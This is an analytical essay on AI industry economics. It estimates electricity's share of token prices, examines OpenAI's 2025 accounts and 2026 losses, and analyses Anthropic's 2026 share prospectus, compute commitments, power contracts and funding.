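The energy per token is a machine's power divided by the number of tokens it generates each second. A chip that draws 1,000 watts and generates 1,000 tokens a second uses 1 joule per token. Chung and colleagues measured 0.312 joules per token for Qwen 3 32B on reasoning problems. At 1,000 watts, that would mean about 3,200 tokens a second, or 25 a second for each of the 128 answers being generated at once.

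A million tokens therefore take 0.087 kilowatt-hours at the chip and about 0.18 for the whole site, and the site's electricity costs 1.5 cents. The closest model with a list price is Qwen3.6-27B, which is newer and slightly smaller. *RECLAIM* (2026), a test of whether agents can reproduce machine learning papers, gives its price as $2.70 per million output tokens. The 1.5 cents of electricity is about 0.6% of that price.

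This is much lower than electricity's share of the cost of a data centre, mostly because the price is so far above the cost of running a busy chip. A B200 rented for $4.95 an hour in April 2026. At 3,200 tokens a second, it would generate 11.5 million tokens an hour, so the rent would be 43 cents per million tokens, and electricity is about 3.5% of that rent. The remaining $2.27 of the price has to cover the hours when the chip has too few customers, as well as staff, other costs and profit. A real service would use more electricity per token than the benchmark, but it would also pay more rent per token.

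Some models sell for much less, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is 28 cents per million output tokens on the same price list. If it used as much energy as Qwen 3 32B, electricity would be about 5% of its price.

Electricity could take a larger share of the price in long agent sessions, because companies charge very little for stored input. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) gives DeepSeek V4 Pro's peak prices per million tokens as $0.044 for stored input, $1.32 for new input and $3.96 for output. At those prices, the Claude Code engineer's tokens would have cost about $120. Electricity would be less than 1% of that on the EcoLogits estimate but 17% on the higher one. This calculation applies DeepSeek's prices to Claude's tokens, and Claude may need more energy than DeepSeek's model. Still, among these figures, it is the strongest evidence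 that the price of power could affect what customers pay.

At Qwen3.6-27B's list price, one kilowatt-hour produces about $15 of output tokens. If power is scarce, a company with customers waiting loses up to $15 in sales for each kilowatt-hour it can't get, even though the electricity would cost only 8 cents.

### Why each token takes less energy and the total still rises

The simplest way to save energy is to answer more people at once. To write a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters (the numbers set in training) from memory, and one fetch can serve 100 answers if the chip is working on them together. In Chung and colleagues' tests, larger batches of answers cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. But each user waits longer for the next token, so a company that promises fast answers has to give up some of the saving.

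Newer chips also tend to use less energy. At the same speed, the B200 used less energy than the older H100 in 63 of 72 comparisons of language models, with a median saving of 35%. The results ranged from 82% less energy to 53% more. The H200, the chip between them, cut the energy per token by 16 to 39% for three small models in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026).

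Activating only some of a model's parameters for each token can also save energy. Qwen 3 30B A3B, which activates only 3 billion of its roughly 30 billion parameters at a time, used 3.6 times less energy per token than the 32-billion-parameter version, which activates all of them. A 235-billion-parameter model of the same kind used more energy than the 32-billion version because it needed several chips. Storing the parameters with less precision saves energy too, but only in large batches. In batches of 8 to 16, it increased energy use by a median of 30%.

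Google reports that the energy used by its median Gemini prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025. Improvements to the models accounted for a factor of 23, and keeping the machines busier accounted for a further factor of 1.4.

Total electricity use has risen anyway, because customers want more tokens and companies keep offering larger models. Uber's price per token halved in a year while its token use grew by 450%, according to *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026). Its spending on tokens would have risen to 2.75 times the earlier level. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that hardware efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year. Dividing 2.5 by 1.4 suggests that the power needed by each quarter's new chips grows about 1.8-fold a year.

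Better efficiency is worth more to a company that is short of power. With the B200's median electricity saving of 35%, a company could generate 54% more tokens on the same grid connection. If it has customers for those tokens, its sales could grow by up to about half without a new site. Otherwise, it saves 35% of its electricity bill, which was already a small part of its costs.

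## OpenAI's 2025 accounts

In 2025, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of about $34 billion, resulting in an operating loss of $20.9 billion. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) made public the audited documents containing these figures, and the Financial Times verified them. Free electricity would probably have reduced the operating loss by 6% or less.

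### Where the $34 billion went

| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | Paid to Microsoft in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 10.59 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 6.05 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 0.53 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 0.04 |
| Total costs | 12.48 | 34.0 | 17.2 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 | |

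OpenAI's research and development spending covers researchers' pay and the computing for experiments and training. About half of it, $10.59 billion, went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier. Zitron thinks this was mostly for training. The other $8.6 billion has to cover staff pay, including shares, and any computing from other suppliers.

Cost of revenue is what a company spends to deliver its products and services, which at OpenAI is mostly inference. Microsoft received 81% of this spending. Sales and marketing spending grew fastest, to five times its 2024 level, and only 9% of it went to Microsoft.

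OpenAI's revenue grew 3.5-fold in 2025 and its costs grew 2.7-fold, so its loss per dollar of revenue fell from $2.37 in 2024 to $1.60. Its total loss still more than doubled.

### Why the net loss was so much larger

OpenAI's net loss was $38.5 billion, far above its operating loss, because of how its investors' stakes were accounted for. Until OpenAI finished changing from a nonprofit into a for-profit company in 2025, its investors held interests that could convert into shares. American accounting rules treat such interests as a debt that rises and falls with the value of the company. As investors valued OpenAI more highly, this debt grew, and OpenAI had to record the increase as a loss. No money left the company, just as none left Anthropic when its convertible notes rose in value.

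The revaluation came to $41.55 billion. Adding the operating loss of $20.92 billion and subtracting about $2.1 billion of net gains from interest and other minor items gives a net loss of $60.35 billion. OpenAI then assigned $21.8 billion of that loss to the other owners of parts of its business, which left $38.53 billion. This last step is probably ordinary accounting, though Zitron describes it as a removal of costs and finds its meaning unclear. When outsiders own part of a business, the company assigns them that part of the loss in its accounts, and the costs stay the same.

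People familiar with the accounts told the Financial Times that the charge shouldn't recur (cited in 赵, 2026, *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍*). But similar revaluations made up much of a further $12.4 billion in non-cash charges in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures from The Information (cited in 龙, 2026, *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*).

The same people told the Financial Times that OpenAI's underlying loss was about $8 billion. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) attributes this figure to leaving out the conversion charge, but that alone reduces the loss only to $20.9 billion. Reaching $8 billion also requires leaving out staff pay in shares, computing that OpenAI bought with credits from Microsoft, and other non-cash items. The lower figure helps estimate how long OpenAI's money will last, but it is a poor measure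 of whether the business is profitable, because new shares dilute the existing owners and OpenAI has to replace used-up credits with cash.

The $8 billion is close to what OpenAI had planned. In documents from the summer of 2025, it expected to spend $22 billion that year and lose $9 billion, according to Fortune (2025). The plan probably left out the same non-cash items. If so, the audited $34 billion doesn't mean that OpenAI overspent by $12 billion.

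### Whether serving users makes money

In 2025, OpenAI had $5.57 billion left after cost of revenue, a gross margin of 43%, up from 28% in 2024. Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* takes these margins as evidence that OpenAI makes money on the users it serves. The trend supports this, since cost of revenue rose by only 52 cents for each additional dollar of revenue in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, the margin was 39%, up from 33% a year earlier.

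OpenAI's 43% margin appears to include the cost of serving free users. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in mid-2026, and only about 50 million of them paid. According to a discussion at Obsolete, OpenAI includes inference for non-paying users in its cost of revenue, while Anthropic lists it as a separate operating expense. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, also counts these inference costs in OpenAI's margin and estimates them at $2.9 billion, or about $3 per free user. If they are counted this way, OpenAI's paying customers are much more profitable than the overall margin suggests.

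According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI“57亿美元销售费用”，比可口可乐还多，可能把毛利率“做高”了*, Zitron suspects the opposite, that OpenAI put some inference costs under sales and marketing, which made the margin look better. The calculations below show how much this matters.

| How OpenAI's costs are counted | Margin in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Paying customers only, if the $2.9 billion for free users is in cost of revenue | 65% |
| As in the accounts | 43% |
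| Microsoft's sales and marketing charge also counts as inference | 39% |
| The $2.9 billion for free users comes on top of cost of revenue | 20% |
| All sales and marketing counts as inference | −1% |

OpenAI probably didn't record a large inference bill under sales and marketing, because Microsoft supplied most of the inference and only $527 million of the payments to Microsoft were recorded there. OpenAI could also have recorded computing from other suppliers there, so a larger bill remains possible. Sacra, a research firm, gives a lower margin of 33% and puts inference at $8.4 billion, $0.9 billion more than the whole audited cost of revenue.

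OpenAI's margin also varies widely between customers. ChatGPT subscribers pay a fixed price, so OpenAI earns most from those who use it least. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes a calculation by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that OpenAI loses money on a subscriber who uses even a quarter of the allowance. A shift towards agents, which use many more tokens than chat, could therefore reduce the margin on subscriptions even as customers become more attached to the product.

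### Investment or running cost

OpenAI's defenders regard the loss as an investment. They argue that users already pay more than it costs to serve them, and that the rest of the money builds models that will earn more later. In line with this view, OpenAI's 2025 plan projected an operating loss of about $74 billion in 2028, followed by substantial profits by 2030. Critics answer that OpenAI can never stop training, because its customers would leave for a rival's newer model. If so, research is a cost of staying in business, much like inference.

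If research is an investment, OpenAI should be able to spread its cost over the years in which the models earn money, as a data centre owner does with chips. If OpenAI charged half of each year's research spending to that year and half to the next, its operating loss for 2025 would fall from $20.9 billion to $15.2 billion. If it charged only the smaller research budget of 2024 against 2025 sales, the loss would be $9.5 billion. Even with no research spending at all, OpenAI would have lost $1.7 billion, because sales, marketing and administration cost more than the $5.57 billion left after cost of revenue.

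So the investment argument depends not just on a positive margin on each user, but also on models earning revenue for long enough to repay their training costs, sales and marketing costs growing more slowly than revenue, and free users eventually bringing in money through subscriptions or advertising. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 and the models sold with it earned about $6 billion and used about $4 billion of inference computing, leaving about $2 billion to cover staff, marketing and the research behind the models.

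More recent models have also quickly faced competition. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and it soon took 23.9% of customer spending on OpenRouter, a service through which developers buy access to many companies' models. Nineteen days after that release, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which reached 33.4% within four weeks. OpenAI's November release, GPT-6.2 Astra, had only 5.9% at the same point after its release that GPT-6 Astra had 23.9%, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Developers on OpenRouter can switch models more easily than a company that has built its work around ChatGPT, so these swings exaggerate how fast OpenAI's customers leave. They still suggest that a model may have months rather than years to earn back its cost.

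The make-up of research spending also supports the critics. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024, with the rest going to experiments and other work that continues from one model to the next. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in December 2026 that the company earns revenue to fund AI development, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its period of investment will end.

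The critics also assume that research spending will keep growing as fast as the money available to pay for it. Many profitable companies spend heavily on research every year. At its 2025 gross margin, and with all its other costs frozen, OpenAI would have broken even on revenue of about $62 billion. But in 2025 its research spending rose by $11.4 billion while its gross profit rose by $4.5 billion, so research spending rose by about $2.50 for every extra dollar of gross profit. Research cost a further $8.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026. On these figures, research is a running cost for now, and OpenAI can become profitable only if research spending rises by far less than gross profit.

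### The electricity inside the bill

OpenAI's accounts have no line for electricity, because its suppliers pay the power companies. Electricity makes up 7% of the yearly cost of a typical American AI data centre. If it made up the same share of Microsoft's $17.2 billion in charges to OpenAI, it would have accounted for about $1.2 billion. If electricity had been free and Microsoft had passed on the whole saving, OpenAI's operating loss would have fallen by about 6%, from $20.9 billion to $19.7 billion. At a share of 14%, as at a site with expensive power, the saving would have been $2.4 billion, or just under 12% of the loss.

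This estimate is rough. The true share could be lower because Microsoft's charges include its profit and may include OpenAI's revenue-share payments, neither of which pays for electricity. Microsoft also runs older chips and pays different power prices than Epoch AI's model assumes. However, the estimate leaves out the electricity used to provide whatever OpenAI bought from other suppliers.

The power that OpenAI's computers draw gives a separate estimate of its electricity cost. If that power grew at a constant percentage rate from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts over 2024 and 2025, it averaged about 1.1 gigawatts during 2025. At a 71% load and 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would have cost about $0.6 billion, or 3% of the operating loss. Even 1.9 gigawatts for the whole year would have cost about $1 billion, so the $1.2 billion estimate is more likely too high than too low.

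By comparison, OpenAI's staff received $2.6 billion in shares in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Cheaper electricity would slightly reduce a loss of this size, but it couldn't turn it into a profit.

### Who covered the gap

OpenAI paid for part of the loss with money from investors. In early 2026 it closed a $122 billion funding round with SoftBank, Nvidia and more than two dozen others, the largest ever for a private company, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). The round valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money and $852 billion after it. OpenAI's cash and securities rose from $40 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $73 billion three months later.

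Microsoft also financed OpenAI less visibly, through computing credits that let OpenAI run its models without paying cash, although the accounts still recorded the full cost. At the end of 2025, OpenAI also owed Microsoft $3.64 billion, more than two months of charges at that year's rate.

The largest sums don't appear in OpenAI's accounts, because its partners borrow to build the data centres and then charge OpenAI for using them. Oracle has borrowed heavily to meet a computing contract worth about $300 billion. In July 2026 OpenAI expected computing and infrastructure worth $856 billion by 2030 but a cash shortfall of $278 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Revenue, which OpenAI expects to reach $350 billion a year by 2030, would cover part of the difference, and borrowing by its partners would cover another part.

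OpenAI has good reason to let others borrow. It has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes its own loans expensive (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). Nvidia has therefore guaranteed up to $105 billion for a data centre project in Ohio where OpenAI will rent the computing. If OpenAI can't pay, Nvidia has to, so lenders can charge an interest rate closer to Nvidia's.

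### The circular-financing criticism

Nvidia has also put $30 billion directly into OpenAI, which spends much of its money on data centres full of Nvidia chips. Critics call this circular financing, because Nvidia's money comes back to it as sales that make demand for chips look stronger than it is. The arrangement also concentrates risk, because if OpenAI's growth stopped, Nvidia would lose a customer and much of its investment, and might have to pay on its guarantee at the same time. 虎嗅网 points out that investors, chip makers and cloud companies have all relied on OpenAI's revenue continuing to rise quickly.

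The usual defence is that suppliers often finance their customers, as car makers do when they lend to buyers, and that this is harmless as long as the final users pay. The figures partly support this. Nvidia's $30 billion is less than 4% of the cost of the computing OpenAI plans to use by 2030, and it wouldn't cover a one-gigawatt site, which Bernstein puts at $35 billion. About 29% of the cost of such a site goes to Nvidia as gross profit, so if OpenAI spent the entire $30 billion this way, Nvidia would recover less than $9 billion as profit.

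Most of OpenAI's revenue comes from customers that are not also its investors. In 2025, SoftBank paid it $867 million and Microsoft paid it $303 million. If all of this counted as revenue, these two investors provided 9% of the total.

The guarantee is harder to defend than the investment because it is larger and becomes riskier when OpenAI's sales disappoint. In early December 2026, the cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default reached a record as similar concerns about OpenAI's finances grew, although Oracle says it has secured all the money it needs to fulfil the contract.

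### OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI's revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second and $10 billion in the third. Its operating loss before stock pay rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Including stock pay, the third-quarter loss was $13.5 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). OpenAI therefore lost $1.35 per dollar of revenue that quarter, down from $1.60 in 2025.

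Growth then stalled. Annualised revenue, an estimate of a year's sales based on current subscriptions and recent usage, was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that this was about 20% less than OpenAI had hoped for, and relays the Wall Street Journal's finding that GPT-6.2 had disappointed customers. OpenAI replied that the technology's economic potential was at a very early stage and that its advertising business was growing rapidly.

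If OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed at its present $50 billion, the company would reach the $35 billion of revenue it expects for 2026. To reach the $105 billion it forecasts for 2027, its annualised revenue would have to average more than twice the present level that year.

OpenAI expects to use $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it forecast in February, and another $40 billion in 2027. It used $3.7 billion in the first quarter, leaving about $41 billion for the rest of the year. Besides training and serving its models, it is paying for its own chip and consumer devices. OpenAI says it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). It can cover its planned shortfall through 2027 without new investors if most of that is cash, but not if much of it is equipment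 or shares in other companies.

Raising more money has become harder for OpenAI. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investor demand fell short of its hopes and it cut the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. By early November it had raised about $11 billion and had to give investors more time. OpenAI filed confidentially for a share listing in June 2026 but has since delayed it to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless market sentiment improved.

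OpenAI's compute commitments have grown from about $665 billion at the end of 2025 to about $750 billion, with payments running to 2030. 龙 notes that most of the earlier total was off the balance sheet and treats it as money OpenAI owes regardless of demand. Some of these contracts may be easier to leave than this suggests, as Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX is. If electricity makes up 7% of the $750 billion, OpenAI has indirectly committed to buying about $50 billion of it, more than the cash it expects to use in 2026. The other $700 billion or so is for chips, buildings, interest and suppliers' profits, which cheaper power would not reduce.

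## Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus

Anthropic is much closer to breaking even than OpenAI. In the third quarter of 2026, its operating loss was 3 cents per dollar of revenue, while OpenAI's was $1.35. But Anthropic has signed contracts to spend about $900 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is more than 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, and some of the power contracts last 20 years.

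Anthropic published its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. It amended the prospectus on November 2 to add third-quarter results and a total for its commitments, and again on November 10 to update the total and set a price range. It sold the shares later that month.

### From profit to loss in three months

Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic 160% of its revenue in 2025 but only 55% in the first half of 2026. According to Kahn, the cost of revenue, which includes the cost of serving customers, rose 135% from a year earlier to $2.4 billion in the first half, while revenue rose 1,300%. Compute cost $8.9 billion in those six months, so at least $6.5 billion of that went to something other than serving customers, probably mostly research on future models.

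| 2026, $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 |
| Compute and infrastructure | about 3.3 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Compute as a share of revenue | about 71% | 48% | 58% |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.67 | 0.97 | −0.57 |

Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion but its operating costs rose by $6.9 billion, which turned a profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company attributes most of the loss to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity.

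Anthropic rents short-term compute when customers want more than its long-term contracts can supply. Short-term compute made up about half of the third-quarter compute bill, and Anthropic says it "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year deals. Anthropic would have broken even if its short-term compute had been 11% cheaper. Without the donation charges, it would have made a $1.4 billion profit.

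The short-term compute matters more than the donations because it uses cash and will recur for as long as Anthropic is short of capacity. Excluding donation charges and staff pay in shares, operating profit rose from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion, but the operating margin fell from 19% to 15%. Lower prices also contributed to the lower margin. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million.

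Electricity probably cost Anthropic about as much as its whole operating loss in the third quarter. CoreWeave spends 5% to 7% of its revenue on utilities, and at that rate Anthropic's compute bill for the quarter included $0.5 billion to $0.7 billion for power. Free electricity could have removed the loss if suppliers had passed on the saving. Because Anthropic was so close to breaking even, 3% more revenue or a 6% discount on compute could also have removed it.

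### What the $895.4 billion consists of

The total in the November 2 amendment combines two kinds of contract. Purchase commitments are fixed or minimum amounts that Anthropic has agreed to buy, mostly from cloud companies. The rest is rent on chips and data centres under leases that Anthropic has signed but that haven't started. Global Data Center Hub gives the split at two earlier dates:

| $ billion | End of 2025 | June 30, 2026 |
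|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitments | 54.6 | 265.6 |
| Leases not yet begun | 50.2 | 321.4 |
| Total | 104.8 | 587.0 |

New and amended agreements after June added about $245 billion. That accounts for most of the remaining increase, although the filing's categories overlap and don't add up exactly.

Google's cloud business is due about $121.3 billion of the total. According to Forlini, Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX have grown to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, and either side can end them on 90 days' notice. Forlini also puts the rent on five-year chip leases under Anthropic Direct at $125.2 billion before interest.

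About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in commitments is conditional, and the other $681.6 billion is firmer. *Anthropic, Amended*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), explains that the conditional contracts either carry termination rights or depend on something that hasn't happened yet, such as a supplier finding finance, a site or a permit. For example, $34.9 billion of the commitment to Lambda, a company that rents out AI computing, ends if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on its building. Nscale, another such company, has promised only to use its best efforts to raise the money it needs.

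The payments extend over almost two decades. The November 10 amendment raised the total slightly, to $900.9 billion, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the dates:

| Period | Payments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
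| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | about $30 billion |

The heaviest payments therefore come between late 2027 and the end of 2030. Almost all of the conditional contracts also fall after September 2027, so Anthropic may pay less than this in those years and get less computing. It may also pay more, because in October it expected to need another $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU computing between 2028 and 2031, which it left out of its table of commitments.

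### Why the commitments aren't debt

Anthropic's computing commitments differ from ordinary debt because it hasn't yet received most of the computing it has agreed to pay for, whereas a borrower has already received the money. If a developer never finishes a building, Anthropic would not normally owe rent on it. American accounting rules therefore keep a lease off the balance sheet until it begins. The leases signed by June start between 2026 and 2028. As each one starts, Anthropic will have to record the future rent as a liability, and its accounts will look much more like those of a company with large debts.

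Some of Anthropic's computing contracts are take-or-pay, which means it must pay for machines even if it doesn't use them. If its sales fell, it could cut hiring and research within months, but it would still owe these payments.

Anthropic might be able to rent out unused capacity, if its contracts allow that. This would work well if it had lost its customers to a rival, which would need more computing, but badly if demand for AI fell everywhere and other companies had spare capacity too.

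### Power for 20 years, chips for five

The longest terms in the prospectus are 20 years, for dedicated power and data centres. The payments rise every year. If they rose by 2% a year, for example, the last payment would be 46% higher than the first, and the total would be 21% higher than if the payments had stayed flat.

Anthropic also bears the uncapped cost of fuel at its planned gas-fired sites. The 1.7 gigawatts of generators reportedly ordered would produce about 10.6 billion kilowatt-hours a year at an average load of 71%. A gas engine typically burns around 8.5 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas per megawatt-hour, so each $1 rise in the price per million Btu would add about $90 million a year to Anthropic's costs. A $10 rise, to several times the usual American price, would add $0.9 billion a year, or a little over 2% of the company's compute spending at the third quarter's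 rate.

A gas shortage would be worse than high gas prices because it would leave the chips idle. Hong notes that Anthropic expects more competition for gas and pipeline capacity in the places that allow on-site plants. The Caterpillar generators should arrive within two years. Anthropic also warns that transformers, turbines and substations can take years to obtain, which helps explain why it signs power contracts so early.

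Anthropic has taken on two further obligations for electricity. It has guaranteed up to $500 million of a power contract held by one of its landlords, so it would have to pay the power company if the landlord couldn't. That amount is less than the cost of a year's electricity for a typical one-gigawatt site. Anthropic has also promised to cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices that its data centres cause, including the cost of new grid equipment. The cost of this promise is much harder to estimate, because that requires working out how much of a price rise is due to one company.

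A site with a 20-year power contract would need about four successive sets of chips on five-year leases. If Anthropic stopped using a one-gigawatt site when the first chip lease ended, the remaining 15 years would cost about $9 billion for electricity and $22 billion for the building, at the costs in Epoch AI's data centre model. Five years of servers and networking cost about the same, at $31 billion. The remaining years of a long site contract can therefore cost as much as a short contract for the chips inside, but electricity is less than a third of that site cost.

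Anthropic accepts this mismatch because data centres take longer to arrange than chips but make up a smaller part of the cost of computing. It signs for buildings and power first so that it can wait to choose the chips until it knows how many it needs. It usually arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. Signing for buildings and power first seems sensible as long as Anthropic keeps growing, because each new generation of chips can use the same building and power. If Anthropic shrinks, the long contracts will be the hardest to escape.

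Electricity makes up 7% of the yearly cost of a typical American data centre. If it makes up the same share of the $900.9 billion, Anthropic has indirectly committed about $63 billion to electricity. The share is probably higher in the later years, when the present chip leases will have ended but the contracts for buildings and power will still be running.

### The share sale and other funding

Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had completed the sale of its shares at $83 each. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had proposed selling 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised about $59 billion at the middle of that range. Investors were keen to buy, and Anthropic instead sold 1.1 billion new shares, raising $91.6 billion before fees.

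Anthropic's IPO price of $83 per share valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on November 19. Anthropic received none of that increase, which went to the investors who had bought at $83.

Seven companies in the computing supply chain (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip maker TSMC) bought another $26.0 billion of shares at the same price. They provided 22% of the money Anthropic raised that month, and several will receive part of it back as payment for chips or computing. But $26.0 billion is only 3% of Anthropic's commitments, so most of the money for its computing has to come from elsewhere.

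Nolan reports that Anthropic already had $146.6 billion in liquidity at the end of September, including cash, short-term investments and a credit line it could draw on. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised about $141 billion over its lifetime and still had $131 billion of it, and concludes that the company has spent very little. That conclusion holds for the past, when Anthropic's commitments were much smaller.

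Anthropic raised some of its money through notes that convert into shares. It records a paper loss on these notes when the value of the shares rises. Changes in the value of such instruments accounted for $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion net loss in the first half, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows $16.3 Billion First-Half Revenue, $80.7 Billion Loss* (2026). They also caused most of the $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter. Mowshowitz regards the notes as effectively converted already, and a company doesn't have to revalue notes once they have become shares.

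Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of cash for chip rent. Anthropic can't draw any of this as cash. The notes carry interest of 9% a year, which Broadcom adds to the amount owed every quarter, so a dollar of rent left unpaid for five years would grow to $1.56. New notes issued during what the contract calls a breach period carry 13%, at which the dollar would grow to $1.90 over the same five years. The arrangement saves Anthropic cash in the years when its payments are heaviest, but makes the chips more expensive.

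Google and Amazon have attached conditions to some of their funding for Anthropic. Google can tie $30 billion to Anthropic's revenue, while Amazon's conditional funding depends on how much computing capacity arrives. Google's condition protects Google, but Anthropic might lose access to the money when sales are disappointing and it needs the money most.

### How landlords borrow against Anthropic's leases

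Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, because other companies are paying to build its data centres. Anthropic first signs a long lease on a data centre that a developer has yet to build. The developer shows lenders the lease as evidence of future income, borrows the cost of construction, and repays the loan from Anthropic's rent. The debt appears in the developer's accounts, but the lenders depend on Anthropic to keep paying rent.

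These lenders want income that doesn't vary with demand for AI or the price of gas, so the contracts require Anthropic to pay for fuel and unused capacity. Anthropic doesn't borrow the money itself, but the developer has to charge it enough rent to cover the interest on the loan. If lenders came to doubt that Anthropic could pay, they would charge higher interest on new projects, and Anthropic's future rents would rise.

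Anthropic warns that if its suppliers can't get finance, "contracted capacity may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". According to Cape Fear Advisors, Elon Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres. Musk's company competes with those suppliers to rent out computing, so he has an interest in making them look weak. But his claim concerns the risk Anthropic describes, which would affect much of the $213.8 billion of conditional contracts.

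If a supplier failed, Anthropic's bills would fall, but it would have too little computing capacity. It would probably have to rent more at short notice, and such rentals contributed to its third-quarter loss. Cape Fear Advisors points out that SpaceX can give notice of termination from early 2027, months before most of the conditional capacity is due. Anthropic could therefore lose its main short-term supply before the replacement is ready.

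### How far revenue could fall

At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic's revenue is $67.8 billion a year. Its commitments require it to pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, so revenue has to rise by 4% just to match those payments.

Revenue will probably rise by more than that. It grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that if the growth rate kept shrinking by the same proportion every quarter, it would be about 15% in the next quarter and almost nothing by the summer of 2027. Anthropic would then take in $81.7 billion over the year, and revenue could fall 13% short of that before it dropped below the payments. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would reach $193.6 billion and could fall 63% short of that before it dropped below the payments.

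Anthropic also has operating costs besides compute and non-cash charges, such as staff pay. These were about $4.5 billion in the third quarter, or $18 billion a year. Adding them to the commitments brings the total to about $89 billion, more than Anthropic would earn on the slower of the two paths. To cover that total from sales, it would need revenue 31% above the present rate.

Anthropic doesn't have to cover all its costs from sales. Its September liquidity and the money it raised in November total about $264 billion before fees. Even with no revenue, it could pay a full year of commitments and other costs and have about $175 billion left.

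After that, if revenue and other costs stayed at their third-quarter level until the end of 2030, Anthropic would take in $288 billion and pay out $529 billion, including $451.6 billion for its commitments. The gap of about $241 billion is slightly less than the $264 billion it has. Revenue could stay about 8% below the third-quarter level without the money running out in that period, but Anthropic would then have almost nothing left to meet another $449 billion of commitments.

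An 8% margin is thin. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who had violated its usage policy, and losing all of them would use up most of the margin. The calculation also counts a credit line that Anthropic would have to repay. But it assumes that every conditional contract goes ahead and that Anthropic pays Broadcom entirely in cash. Anthropic could also reduce its payments by ending the SpaceX agreements early. A company whose sales had stopped growing would surely use some of these options.

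### Customers who can leave

At the end of June, Anthropic had signed customer contracts that would bring in about $10.8 billion in future revenue, 15% of what it has to pay in the year to September 2027. Most of the rest will have to come from customers who are free to leave. Anthropic says in the prospectus that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and that it expects its growth to slow. It has begun offering lower prices to customers who sign for several years and agree to a minimum spend.

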